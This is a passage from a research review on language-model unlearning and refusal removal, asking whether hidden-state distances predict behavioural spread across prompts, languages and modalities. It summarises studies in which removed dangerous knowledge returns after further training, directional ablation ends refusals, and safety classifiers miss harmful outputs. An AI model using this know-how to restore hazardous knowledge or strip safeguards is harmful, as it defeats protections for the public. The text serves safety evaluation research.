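Content returning after more training isn't the same as removal spreading, but the two are mathematically related. Let $L_p$ be the model's loss on prompt $p$ with its original answer, and $g_p$ the gradient of that loss, the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. One small step of gradient ascent on prompt $q$ changes the loss on $p$ to

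$$L_p(\theta+\eta\,g_q)\approx L_p(\theta)+\eta\,g_p\cdot g_q,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Ordinary training on $q$ reverses the sign of the last term. If training on one prompt helps restore another, then unlearning the first should also help remove the second, at least for small steps from the same parameters.

Yoon and colleagues found that the same-form set was closer to the forgotten questions in both gradients and hidden states, and that it brought back more names. This is a rare case in which both measures agree with behaviour and with each other. But they took both measurements in the unlearned model. Forecasting where a removal will spread requires the same comparison in the original model.

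They also changed the form directly by rewriting the forget-set questions in varied styles, which lowered their similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After enough unlearning with the varied questions, the names no longer came back. The varied questions also did less damage to the model's answers about authors it was meant to remember. A score for how closely those answers matched the correct ones was 0.10 after unlearning with uniform questions and 0.41 with varied ones. This is the best evidence here that form affects spread as well as return, although the varied questions also needed less training, which would reduce damage by itself.

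Closeness in topic and closeness in form probably both matter. RippleBench shows that losses decline with distance in topic among questions of one form, and the author experiment shows that a shared form can outweigh a shared topic. A better test would include questions on the same topic in different forms and questions of the same form on different topics. It would also have to vary the kind of fact requested, which Yoon and colleagues' main comparison does not separate from form.

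### Prompts that nobody wrote

The main limitation of measuring behaviour is that it covers only the prompts in the test. RippleBench has 352,961 prompts, but all are harmless four-option questions in English, based on facts that Claude selected from Wikipedia. A model could answer every question correctly and still have lost the ability to explain the same facts in a paragraph, or still comply with a dangerous request that no one would think to write from an encyclopaedia article.

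Although the total is large, each topic has only five questions, so one wrong answer changes a topic's score by 20 points. The curve is reliable because it averages thousands of questions at each distance, but it doesn't show which topics lost points. A 20-point drop at some distance could mean that every topic there lost 20 points, or that half lost 40 and the rest lost nothing.

More questions help, but they also take more work. Che and colleagues trained 64 models, and testing them all on every RippleBench question would require about 22.6 million answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but open answers to harmful requests need a judge, and someone must first write the requests.

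One alternative is to search for failures instead of fixing the questions in advance. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generates test cases both close to the unlearned content and much farther away. In the worst case, 98.7% of them produced irrelevant or nonsensical answers, even though standard benchmarks had shown little damage. This kind of search can't estimate how often ordinary prompts would fail, but it can find losses that nobody had thought to test for.

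## Does the size of an internal change match the change in behaviour?

If hidden states always moved in proportion to the change in behaviour, a developer could measure how far a removal had spread without reading a single answer. Even very simple networks offer no such guarantee. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, which turn an input $x$ into a hidden state $W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2W_1x$. For any reversible matrix $G$,

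$$W_2W_1x=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x,$$

so a network can have quite different hidden states, $GW_1x$, and still give the same output. It can also keep its hidden states and change its output, if only $W_2$ changes. They found one important exception. Networks that still work when their parameters change slightly at random have much less freedom in how they represent their inputs.

Two sets of hidden states can preserve the same information about the input and still produce different behaviour. For example, adding the same vector to every hidden state destroys no information, yet it can end every refusal. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations guarantee similar function, but it measures similarity by the information preserved about the input and defines function by what a decoder could extract. A chat model's later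 layers are fixed and may not use everything a decoder could extract, so the guarantee does not extend to the model's behaviour.

These results show that the size of an internal change can fail to match its effect on behaviour. But real edits start from a trained model and often change it only slightly, so the two might still match well in practice.

### A small change with a large effect

Balaji and colleagues found the clearest mismatch when they unlearned harmful content in three models that accept text and images. All three contain a LLaMA-family language model but connect it to the image differently. LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) turns the image into tokens and places them beside the text tokens. InstructBLIP (also 7 billion) first compresses the image into 32 tokens. IDEFICS (9 billion) feeds in image information through extra layers spread throughout the language model.

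Each model was trained on either 1,500 harmful text prompts or 1,500 harmful prompts with images, then tested on the other type of prompt. Training made the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. In the table, "not refused" is the share of answers that contain none of 28 refusal phrases, and "harmful" is the share that the LlamaGuard classifier flagged. Each cell gives the rate before and after unlearning.

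| Model | Text unlearned, images tested: not refused | Text unlearned, images tested: harmful | Images unlearned, text tested: not refused | Images unlearned, text tested: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0% | 0.3% → 0% | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

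They then computed debiased CKA separately for harmful and safe texts and images, with 100 examples of each. It stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, mostly on harmful inputs of the kind used in training. In five of the six combinations of model and training medium, a lower CKA on the other medium went with stronger transfer. The exception was LLaVA after unlearning from text. Its CKA on harmful images was still 0.95, although the share it didn't refuse had fallen from 86% to 1%.

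Five out of six is weaker support for CKA than it sounds. Transfer from text to images was nearly complete in all three models, so only the three image-to-text results have much variation for CKA to explain. One of those, for IDEFICS, is unstable. Balaji and colleagues ran that test twice, apparently training the same part of the model on the same data, and the share not refused was 31.9% in one run and 4.2% in the other. IDEFICS had also given almost no harmful answers to the test images before unlearning, so only its refusals could show any transfer from text.

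#### Boundary or common shift

Balaji and colleagues explain the exception as a "boundary effect", in which unlearning changed what happens at a decision boundary that text and images share at LLaVA's output, without moving the hidden states of images. This is hard to reconcile with their training method, which added small trainable parts to the language model's attention components and froze everything else. The final step from hidden state to output was therefore the same before and after unlearning, so if the first word of an answer changed, the last hidden state before it must have moved.

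A simpler explanation is that the hidden states of all harmful images moved in roughly the same direction. Training pushed the model towards one fixed refusal for every harmful prompt, which could easily cause such a shift. CKA ignores a shift shared by every input, and they computed it on harmful images alone. If they had included safe images in the same set, a shift that affected only the harmful ones would have changed the relative positions of the hidden states and lowered the score. The distance between the average hidden states before and after unlearning would also have revealed the shift, but they don't report it.

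The choice of tokens might also matter, but the paper doesn't specify it. If the measurement averaged over all tokens, a change at the end of the prompt would be heavily diluted in LLaVA, where a picture takes up hundreds of tokens, and much less in InstructBLIP, where it takes up 32. Consistent with this, InstructBLIP showed the earliest and deepest drops in CKA.

It's also unclear how specific the behavioural change was to harmful prompts. After unlearning from text, LLaVA was tested on harmless questions only in text form, where its accuracy fell from 10.5% to 8.5%. The results for harmful images would look the same if the model had begun to refuse all images, including harmless ones.

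The test images were pictures of written requests. The 58% to 69% recovery described earlier came from another 90 such pictures, in a wider range of styles. It counts every answer without a refusal phrase, whereas LlamaGuard flagged only 16% to 39% as harmful. The true share of harmful answers is probably between these figures, because many answers without a refusal phrase were nonsense, and human annotators found that LlamaGuard missed 74% of the harmful answers given after unlearning. Transfer therefore depended heavily on how the request was written, even in the case where it looked almost perfect. Balaji and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to predict transfer without testing it.

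Training on text and training on images changed the parameters of similar layers by similar amounts, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 depending on the model. But in LLaVA and IDEFICS, the effects of training transferred much better from text to images than from images to text, so the size and location of the parameter changes didn't predict transfer either.

### A large change that forgetting did not need

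Hidden states can also move a long way without the movement being necessary for forgetting. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, took models that had already unlearned their target and trained copies of them to behave more like the original on other text, without letting the target knowledge return. They call whatever can be undone in this way recoverable drift. They measure internal displacement as

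$$D_I=100\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_s\left\|P\,(h_{\text{new}}(s)-h_{\text{old}}(s))\right\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_s\left\|P\,h_{\text{old}}(s)\right\|_2^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

$s$ is a piece of text unrelated to the target, $P$ keeps only the directions that matter most for text the model should retain, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means the hidden states did not move in those directions, and 100 means the typical movement was as large as the original hidden states.

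Across several unlearning methods, the extra training generally reduced this displacement and left forgetting almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues show the displacement only in a plot, but they give exact behavioural results for their own method, which has a forgetting stage and a recovery stage. The table shows these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WMDP here averages biology and cybersecurity, and MMLU is again the general exam.

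| Model | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| After forgetting, without recovery | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| After forgetting and recovery | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| After recovery with no limit on what returns | 44.6% | 64.8% |

Recovery restored 5.9 of the 10.5 points lost on the general exam, while WMDP accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error. More than half of the general damage was therefore unnecessary for this level of forgetting. Unrestricted recovery added only one more point on the general exam but restored about half of the dangerous knowledge the model had lost.

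This is good evidence that displacement on unrelated text doesn't measure how well the removal worked on its target. Reducing the displacement went along with better exam scores, so the evidence doesn't show that the displacement was harmless. But the gains varied between methods, so a given reduction in displacement didn't correspond to a fixed change in behaviour.

A stronger removal can even spread less. After unlearning with a version of NPO, a model's answers to questions about fictitious authors had an overlap of 0.31 with the text it was meant to forget, and it scored 63% on questions about real authors. With Chen and colleagues' method, the overlap was 0.10 and the score on real authors was 74%.

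Some of the undone movement might still have had an effect that ordinary tests miss, such as making the knowledge harder to relearn. After 32 steps of further training on harmless data, their full method kept 70% of its forgetting, compared with 62% for RMU and 48% for a version of their method without the limit on what returns. They don't report this test for the model before recovery, so it's unclear whether the undone movement had made the forgetting more durable.

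Large internal changes can also be damage. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), a study of image models, describes a case in which one unlearning method seemed to remove more of the forgotten content than others. The unlearned model had low CKA similarity to the original, but it also had low accuracy on the images it was supposed to retain. The study attributes the method's apparent success to general destruction of the hidden states.

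### The common shift and the changes specific to each question

The size of an internal change might match the change in behaviour more closely if the internal change is split into a part common to all prompts and a part specific to each one. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* measured both parts and tested behaviour. Its models learned facts about 200 fictitious authors in one or more of five languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish). They then unlearned two of those authors in a single language by being trained to prefer an "I don't know" answer to the correct one.

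The common shift was stable across layers, while the question-specific changes grew towards the output. If larger internal changes had larger effects, the question-specific changes in late layers should affect behaviour most.

An intervention suggests that the common part of the change, which CKA would miss, accounts for much of the forgetting. The researchers made the models unlearn a separate group of authors and averaged the resulting change in the hidden states. They then subtracted this average from the hidden states of models that had unlearned the original two authors. This restored over half of the lost performance on English questions in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 90% in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Subtracting random vectors of the same length restored much less. The average came only from English questions, but subtracting it also restored some answers in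 the other languages, especially Chinese.

The recovery figures are upper limits because the researchers tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions themselves. A vector can also restore answers without being the reverse of what suppressed them. Still, this vector was derived from authors other than those in the forgotten questions, so it can't have restored the facts by containing them.

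The common shift was largest in Chinese, where it spiked in the middle layers, but unlearning didn't reduce Qwen's scores unusually far in that language. When Qwen learned and unlearned the facts in the same language, its score fell by 94% to 97% in every language. When it did both in English, its score on Chinese questions fell by only 4 points from 14, a smaller share than in German, Russian or Turkish.

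The unlearned models also remained far from the original model, which had never been trained on any of the authors. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. But these models retain information about the other 198 authors, so their hidden states should differ from the original's even if unlearning completely removed the information about the two. A model trained on only the 198 would be a much better reference.

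### Behaving like a retrained model without resembling one

Image classifiers make that better comparison affordable. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, removed 3,000 training pictures from transformers that classify images and compared the results with models retrained without those pictures. They scored behaviour by

$$\text{ToW}=(1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

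where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten pictures, the retained pictures or new ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the two models differ by 5 points on each set, the score is $0.95^3\approx0.86$.

The best method combines gradient ascent on the pictures to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest. It raised one small model's score from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.93 and another's from 0.67 to 0.98, so their behaviour moved most of the way to that of the retrained models. But when compared using CKA, an unlearned model's hidden states were not necessarily closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal states that retraining would give.

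Yong and colleagues, who also worked with image classifiers, interpreted a similar mismatch as a sign of incomplete forgetting. When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy on the forgotten pictures with the result of an attack that guesses which pictures were in the training data, the scores were lower, at 0.84 and 0.90, so some trace of those pictures may also have remained here.

Zhao and colleagues also compared hidden states for only two methods in two models, and didn't report how similar two retrained models would be to each other. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between retrained models was only about 0.80. We can hardly expect an unlearned model to match one retrained model more closely than a second retrained model would. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to require an exact internal match, but we can't use it to decide how large a mismatch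 is acceptable.

### Transfer that differs by direction

Most of the distances in use are symmetric, meaning that the distance from $p$ to $q$ equals the distance from $q$ to $p$. Transfer often isn't. Let $T(q\to p)$ be the effect on $p$ of a removal aimed at $q$. A forecast based only on a symmetric distance gives the same value in both directions, so in at least one of them its error must be at least

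$$\tfrac12\,\bigl|T(q\to p)-T(p\to q)\bigr|.$$

The best test of this needs a single starting model that knows the same facts equally well in every language. Two models in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* come close. Both learned the facts about the authors in all five languages and scored between 82% and 100% in each. The table shows how many points the score in one language fell after unlearning in the other.

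| Languages | Gemma: first unlearned, second tested | Gemma: second unlearned, first tested | Qwen: first unlearned, second tested | Qwen: second unlearned, first tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Turkish | 76 | 14 | 49 | 32 |
| English, Russian | 39 | 9 | 19 | 13 |
| English, German | 70 | 56 | 45 | 39 |
| German, Turkish | 38 | 15 | 28 | 30 |
| English, Chinese | 11 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

In Gemma, unlearning in English removed almost all of the knowledge in Turkish, but unlearning in Turkish left most of the English knowledge in place, even though it lowered the Turkish score by 74 points out of 82. A symmetric distance has to predict the same drop in both directions, and its best forecast, 45 points, is wrong by 31 points each time.

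The differences are much smaller in Qwen, where the margins of error overlap for English and Turkish. The Gemma results come from a single run, so some of the asymmetry may be chance.

A symmetric distance can't perfectly predict how unlearning spreads between two languages, because the effect depends on which one was unlearned, but it could still be useful. Across all 20 combinations of unlearned and tested languages, a symmetric distance that perfectly predicted each pair's average would explain 72% of the variation in Gemma and 90% in Qwen.

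#### Where the asymmetry comes from

For one small step of gradient ascent, transfer should be symmetric, because the rise in loss derived earlier, $\eta\,g_p\cdot g_q$, is the same in both directions. But developers don't usually take one fixed step. Suppose they train until the loss on the target has risen by a chosen amount $c$. The step on $q$ must then be $c/\|g_q\|^2$, so, with transfer measured as a rise in loss,

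$$T(q\to p)\approx c\,\frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\|g_q\|^2},\qquad\frac{T(q\to p)}{T(p\to q)}\approx\frac{\|g_p\|^2}{\|g_q\|^2}.$$

A target that responds weakly to training needs a larger step, which also has a larger effect on other prompts. The approximation becomes inaccurate over a long training run, but it shows how transfer can be asymmetric even when the overlap between two prompts is the same in both directions.

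Differences in margin, which also complicated the refusal-removal results, are another possible cause. A symmetric distance could still be useful here if researchers combined it with a measure of each prompt's margin.

Many published asymmetries are harder to interpret than the multilingual one, because the two experiments differ in more than direction. Balaji and colleagues used one dataset to unlearn text and another to unlearn images. They tested the text unlearning on 500 pictures and the image unlearning on 72 written prompts, some of which asked indirect or academic questions that a model might reasonably answer. Part of the difference between the directions may therefore come from the tests. The finding that the safety probe worked on knowledge refusals, but not the reverse, may also reflect how the researchers built the prompts.

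#### Measures with a direction

The objection doesn't apply to every measure. Mushtaq and colleagues compared one domain's concept vector with another domain's hidden states, and the result can change when the two domains are swapped. The ranks in RippleBench can also change in this way.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* tested a directional measure that uses only the model's answers. Before unlearning, the researchers asked questions in one language and recorded how much the model's score improved when it was told to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts, rather than in the language of the question. A large improvement suggests that the model can use questions in the first language to retrieve knowledge it can express only in the second. Across the 20 ordered pairs of languages in Qwen, the improvement had a correlation of 0.50 with how much unlearning in the question's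 language damaged the knowledge in the other language.

That makes it a modest predictor, explaining about a quarter of the variation. In the published scores, the larger improvement went with the larger transfer for seven of the ten pairs of languages, while guessing the direction would get five right on average. These comparisons involve models that learned the facts in different languages, so they don't isolate direction as well as the five-language models do. Nobody has reported how well hidden-state distances predict the same transfer scores.

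### Distances that the training objective sets

Because RMU and circuit breaking train hidden states directly, distances on their training prompts are no evidence of a wider effect. With RMU, the developer's settings even determine how large the distance is. Training moves the hidden state $h$ of harmful text towards the random target $c\,u$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to $h$, so if training succeeds, the distance moved is about

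$$\|h-c\,u\|_2\approx\sqrt{\|h\|_2^2+c^2}.$$

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) points out that in RMU, $c$ determines the size of the shift in hidden states, and that one variant sets $c$ from the length of the original hidden states. If the original hidden state has length 10, it moves about 22.4 units when the developer sets $c$ to 20 and about 41.2 when $c$ is 40. The distance almost doubles, though the model may have forgotten no more. The developer also chooses the layer at which the loss applies and the layers that training may change, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes separately. A plot of distance by layer will therefore partly reflect those choices.

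The retain term also keeps distances on the retain set small. A removal with a large distance on the forget set and a small one on the retain set would therefore look contained, even if hidden states had moved far on all other prompts.

CKA is hard to interpret after RMU. If RMU training reached its target exactly, all hidden states from the forget set would be the same point. Subtracting their average would leave only zeros, and CKA would be zero divided by zero. In practice the states scatter slightly around the target, so CKA compares the original arrangement with this residual scatter. The Representation Unlearning Score from Le and colleagues is higher when CKA with the original model is low on the forget set, so RMU could score well simply because training had moved the states close to a single point.

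Forgetting doesn't require such a collapse. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a method that removes only the statistical dependence between a hidden state and the next token. It measures this dependence with a quantity called HSIC, where lower values mean less dependence, and proves that

$$\text{HSIC}(Z,X)\le L_k^2\,d\,\hat p_{\max}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}.$$

$Z$ is the hidden states, $X$ is the tokens that follow them, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\hat p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common next token, and $L_k$ is a constant that depends on the similarity measure used for hidden states. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}$ is the part of RMU's loss that applies to the forget set. When this loss is near zero, the hidden states contain almost no information about the next token. The converse doesn't hold, because hidden states can be uninformative about the next token and still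 differ from one another and lie far from RMU's target.

The direction of an internal change also affects which other behaviours change. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with one associated with truthfulness. Two 7-billion-parameter models unlearned the dangerous material and improved on a test of truthful answers. That test was unrelated to the forget set, and measuring how far the hidden states moved on the forget set wouldn't have predicted the improvement.

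Even on prompts outside both training sets, it may be better after RMU to measure how close a hidden state has come to $c\,u$ than how far it has moved. Dang and colleagues explained why a model gives poor answers when its hidden states lie near that point, but a state that has moved far in some other direction may still produce a good answer.

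## Which controls and statistics a distance measure needs

A distance measure can match behaviour in one experiment for reasons that won't hold in the next. The near and far prompts may differ in length or in how often the model refused them before it was edited. The researcher may have tried 30 layers and reported the best one, or every result may come from a single edited model. The behaviour scores may also be wrong. Researchers can check for each of these problems, but few studies of unlearning or refusal removal check for all of them.

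### How much retrained models differ from each other

If a retrained model is available, the natural test is whether unlearning brings the hidden states closer to that model's. But retrained models also differ from one another, with a CKA of about 0.80 in the experiment by Yong and colleagues, so a single one is a poor reference.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, therefore compared groups of image classifiers. One group of 20 was retrained without a fifth of the pictures, each from a different random start, and eight more groups of 20 came from eight unlearning methods. In each model, they found the main patterns in how the hidden states vary across a shared set of pictures. They then matched similar patterns across the models in a group and called each set of matches a feature. If $w_t$ is the strength of feature $t$ in the reference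 group, the share of that group's features missing from another group is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}},\qquad d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\!\left(1,\frac{\rho_t}{\gamma}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the strongest correlation between feature $t$ and any pattern in the other group, and $\gamma$ is the correlation at which a match counts as complete. $D$ is 0 if every feature has a complete match and 1 if no feature has even a partial match.

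Unlike CKA, $D$ depends on which models are the reference. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are equally strong and at right angles. If the retrained model has both and the unlearned model has only $a$, unlearning has destroyed a useful feature, and CKA is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. CKA is the same if the retrained model has only $a$ and the unlearned model still has both, although here unlearning has failed to remove $b$. $D$ counts lost features when the retrained models are the reference, and features that should have been removed when the unlearned models are the reference.

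Models that had lost more features generally did worse on a new task. Dolgova and colleagues froze the networks and trained new output layers to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained models reached 90.3% accuracy. Across the original model and the eight unlearning methods, accuracy fell as $D$ rose, from 89.7% at 0.049 to 75.5% at 0.160, with a rank correlation of −0.95. However, the original model had the lowest $D$ although it had forgotten nothing, so a count of lost features has to be combined with a count of leftover ones to measure forgetting. The measure is also lenient, since it counts a feature as recovered if just one of the 20 unlearned models has it.

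Comparing only with the original model can also mislead. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a small example with two signals. The first, a shortcut, predicts the right label for all the data. The second predicts the right label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set, and these two effects cancel exactly, so a model trained on all the data relies on the shortcut. Deleting the forget set, however small, makes the second signal useful, and a model retrained on the remaining data relies on it almost entirely. Correct unlearning would therefore produce a feature that the original model never had, and a comparison with the original would count that feature as a side effect.

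*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots each unlearned image classifier's CKA with the original model against its CKA with a retrained model. A good result has low CKA with the original and high CKA with the retrained model. The paper's own method came closest to this, but only after the researchers searched for its best editing strength, which tilts the comparison in its favor.

Researchers usually have no retrained model for harmful content, but they can still measure ordinary variation. They can repeat an edit with several random seeds and train a copy of the original model on only the retain set for the same number of steps. If the hidden states move as far in that copy as in the unlearned model, the movement comes from further training rather than the removal.

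### Differences between the prompts

Prompts near the forget set and prompts far from it should have similar refusal rates before the edit. Suppose the near prompts are harmful requests and the far ones are questions about cooking and travel. The far ones can't lose any refusals, because the model never refused them. Any refusal removal that works at all will then produce a correlation between distance and lost refusals, even if the distance reflects only subject matter.

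Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, measured a similar problem in scores meant to show whether a response is safe. The study used four models that turn text into vectors and two large collections of responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It reported results as the chance that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

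Kadadekar then computed the scores from the prompts alone. They still reached 0.679 to 0.731 on one collection and 0.741 to 0.831 on the other, because some prompts mostly lead to unsafe responses. When the comparison was limited to prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response, the first range fell to 0.522 to 0.548. The prompt-only score on the second collection was then exactly 0.500, because the two responses in each pair shared a prompt.

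The training and test sets had no prompts in common, but new prompts on familiar subjects were enough to cause this. The same could easily happen in a study of spread that trains on some harmful prompts and tests on others, where a distance may work only because it reflects the prompts' subject.

The remedy is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same subject, length and grammatical form, as Son and colleagues did when they compared two kinds of refusal. If a distance still separates affected prompts from unaffected ones, subject matter can't explain the separation.

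Simple properties of the text make a useful baseline. In the second collection, response length alone scored 0.595, and 12 surface features, such as punctuation and word length, scored 0.640. A response's similarity to the average safe response scored 0.457 to 0.501, no better than guessing.

That last result also matters for any study that measures how close prompts are to the centre of the forget set. If $\mu_s$ is the average vector of safe responses and $\mu_u$ that of unsafe ones, the average safe response beats the average unsafe one on similarity to $\mu_s$ by

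$$\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2-\mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|},$$

which can be negative. With $\mu_s=(0.8,0.1)$ and $\mu_u=(0.9,-0.1)$, it is $(0.65-0.71)/0.81\approx-0.07$, so unsafe responses look more like the safe average than safe ones do. In Kadadekar's data, the two averages had cosines of at least 0.825, so this happens easily.

Scoring responses along the difference $\mu_s-\mu_u$ avoids the problem. It raised the results to 0.588–0.738 on the same vectors. This suggests that a study of spread should measure whether a prompt is closer to the forget set than to a comparison set, not only how close it is to the forget set.

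### Choosing a layer

Distances at an early layer may reflect little more than wording. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave a 64-layer model 108 sets of prompts, each with the same content in three grammatical forms. A simple classifier told the forms apart almost perfectly at every layer, but whether the model would refuse was much harder to predict from the early layers. On Kadadekar's scale, predictions along a refusal direction first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

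A distance measured at layer 1 would therefore have separated these prompts clearly but revealed little about refusals. These results come from one model and one type of rewording, so layer 31 may not suit other models or rewordings. Researchers using another model would need to find the corresponding layers in it.

Researchers also need to choose the layer using different prompts from those in the final test. Suppose a study computes the correlation between distance and behaviour across seven categories of prompt, at each of 32 layers. If the distances were pure noise and the layers independent, the chance of at least one layer showing a correlation significant at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{32}\approx81\%$. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

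Xu and colleagues handled the choice of layer well because it didn't depend on the prompts they analysed afterwards. They tested layers 51 to 55 by copying hidden states from answered prompts into matched refused ones and checking whether the refusal ended. It ended in all seven suitable cases at every layer. They then chose layer 52 by a secondary rule set beforehand and confirmed it on seven cases from new prompts, though both samples are small.

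Picking the layer with the largest effect would have been a mistake. A related test swapped the hidden states at a layer and measured how much of the difference in the model's preference for its first word disappeared. The figure was at most 3% up to layer 24, about 40% at layer 37, 88% at layer 52 and 100% at layer 64. The 100% at layer 64 was guaranteed, because the final hidden state determines the first word.

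Reporting the average over a range of layers chosen in advance is a simple safeguard. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of political censorship, did this for classifiers trained to recognise politically sensitive prompts from hidden states. For six of eight models, average accuracy over the middle and later layers was within 6 percentage points of accuracy at the best layer. For GLM-4, the average was 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at the best layer.

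### Control directions and shuffled labels

If removing a direction from the hidden states changes behaviour, the cause might be that specific direction, or any edit of that size might do similar damage. To find out which, researchers also remove unrelated or random directions and compare the effects.

Frank removed a direction associated with politically sensitive subjects from five models. As controls, Frank also removed a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction, each at six layers. The paper reports the results as percentages, but the numbers of prompts are more informative.

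| Model | Prompts tested | Refused before the edit | Largest change from a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 2 | 2 |

Frank reports that removing the political direction ended all refusals in every model, while no control changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 points. But Phi-4-mini refused only three prompts to begin with, and one control changed four answers, raising the number of refusals to seven, though Frank describes this as a change in a single prompt. In DeepSeek-R1, removing the direction ended all refusals by changing two answers, and a control also changed two. These two models therefore provide almost no evidence that the political direction is special.

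The evidence from Qwen3-8B looks much better, with an effect of 17 refusals compared with two for the control. But a political direction computed from a broader set of prompts lowered the model's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a difference of roughly four prompts. The apparent specificity therefore depends on which prompts are used to compute the direction.

A random direction is also a weak control for ablation, because removing it usually changes the hidden state very little. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, the component of a hidden state along a random direction is typically $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ of its length. A fairer control moves the hidden state as far as the real edit does. To restore missing refusals, Xu and colleagues added a fixed vector to the hidden states. This restored refusals in 11 of 15 new cases, while random vectors of the same length did so in at most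 two.

Dolgova and colleagues used a similar control. Putting the missing features back into an unlearned image classifier recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on new tasks, while adding random features did not. In a second test, they also removed leftover features and measured how closely the models behaved like retrained ones after further training. Removing the leftovers and adding random features helped, though less than removing them and adding the missing ones, so part of the improvement came from the removal alone.

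Classifiers trained on hidden states need a different control, a comparison with shuffled labels on prompts left out of training. Frank trained a classifier to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 others, using 4,096 coordinates, and it was 100% accurate. Accuracy was also 100% for separating food from technology and for randomly shuffled labels, because with so many coordinates and so few prompts, some boundary will fit any labelling. On prompts left out of training, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, compared with 73% to 100% for the true labels.

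Leaving out a whole category is a harder test, because the classifier's training data then contains no prompts on that subject. Frank's classifiers also did well here, averaging 93.8% to 100% accuracy at the best layer. But some categories had only two test prompts, so accuracy on each of those could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

#### How many prompts a direction needs

Directions estimated from a few prompts can be badly wrong. Frank first computed each model's safety direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then from 120 pairs. With more pairs, the cosine between the safety and political directions fell from 0.83 to 0.06 in Yi-1.5-9B and rose from −0.11 to 0.93 at an early layer of GLM-4. The eight-pair estimate would have led to the opposite conclusion in both models. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

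Even with more pairs, the result can depend on which prompts are used. When Frank used a different set of political prompts, the value for GLM-4 fell from 0.93 to 0.16. A study should therefore compute its distances from at least two independently written sets of prompts and report all the results.

Behavioural results are just as unstable in small samples. Frank compared models' censorship rates on questions about China and on matched questions about Western countries. The difference for Kimi-K2 was 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind, but 9 points with 32. For Baidu's ERNIE, the difference went from −50 to +74.

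### Many prompts and few edits

Suppose researchers remove refusals on one subject and test six prompts. Three near prompts, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the target, each lose 60 points of refusal. Three far prompts, at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each lose 10. The correlation between distance and loss is

$$r=\frac{-45}{\sqrt{0.58\times3750}}\approx-0.96,$$

and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.002. But within the near group, the closest prompt lost exactly as much as the farthest, and the same is true within the far group. Anyone who knew which prompts were in the same category as the target could have predicted all six losses perfectly without measuring a distance. A straight line fitted to the distances does worse, predicting losses from 66 to 51 points in the near group and from 19 to 4 in the far group.

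To find out whether distance adds anything, we can allow each category its own average loss in each edit:

$$\Delta_{e,p}=a_{e,k(p)}+b\,d_{e,p}+\text{error}.$$

$\Delta_{e,p}$ is the loss on prompt $p$ after edit $e$, $d_{e,p}$ is the prompt's distance from the target, and $a_{e,k(p)}$ is the average level for the prompt's category, $k(p)$. The coefficient $b$ then depends only on differences within categories. In the example, $b$ is 0.

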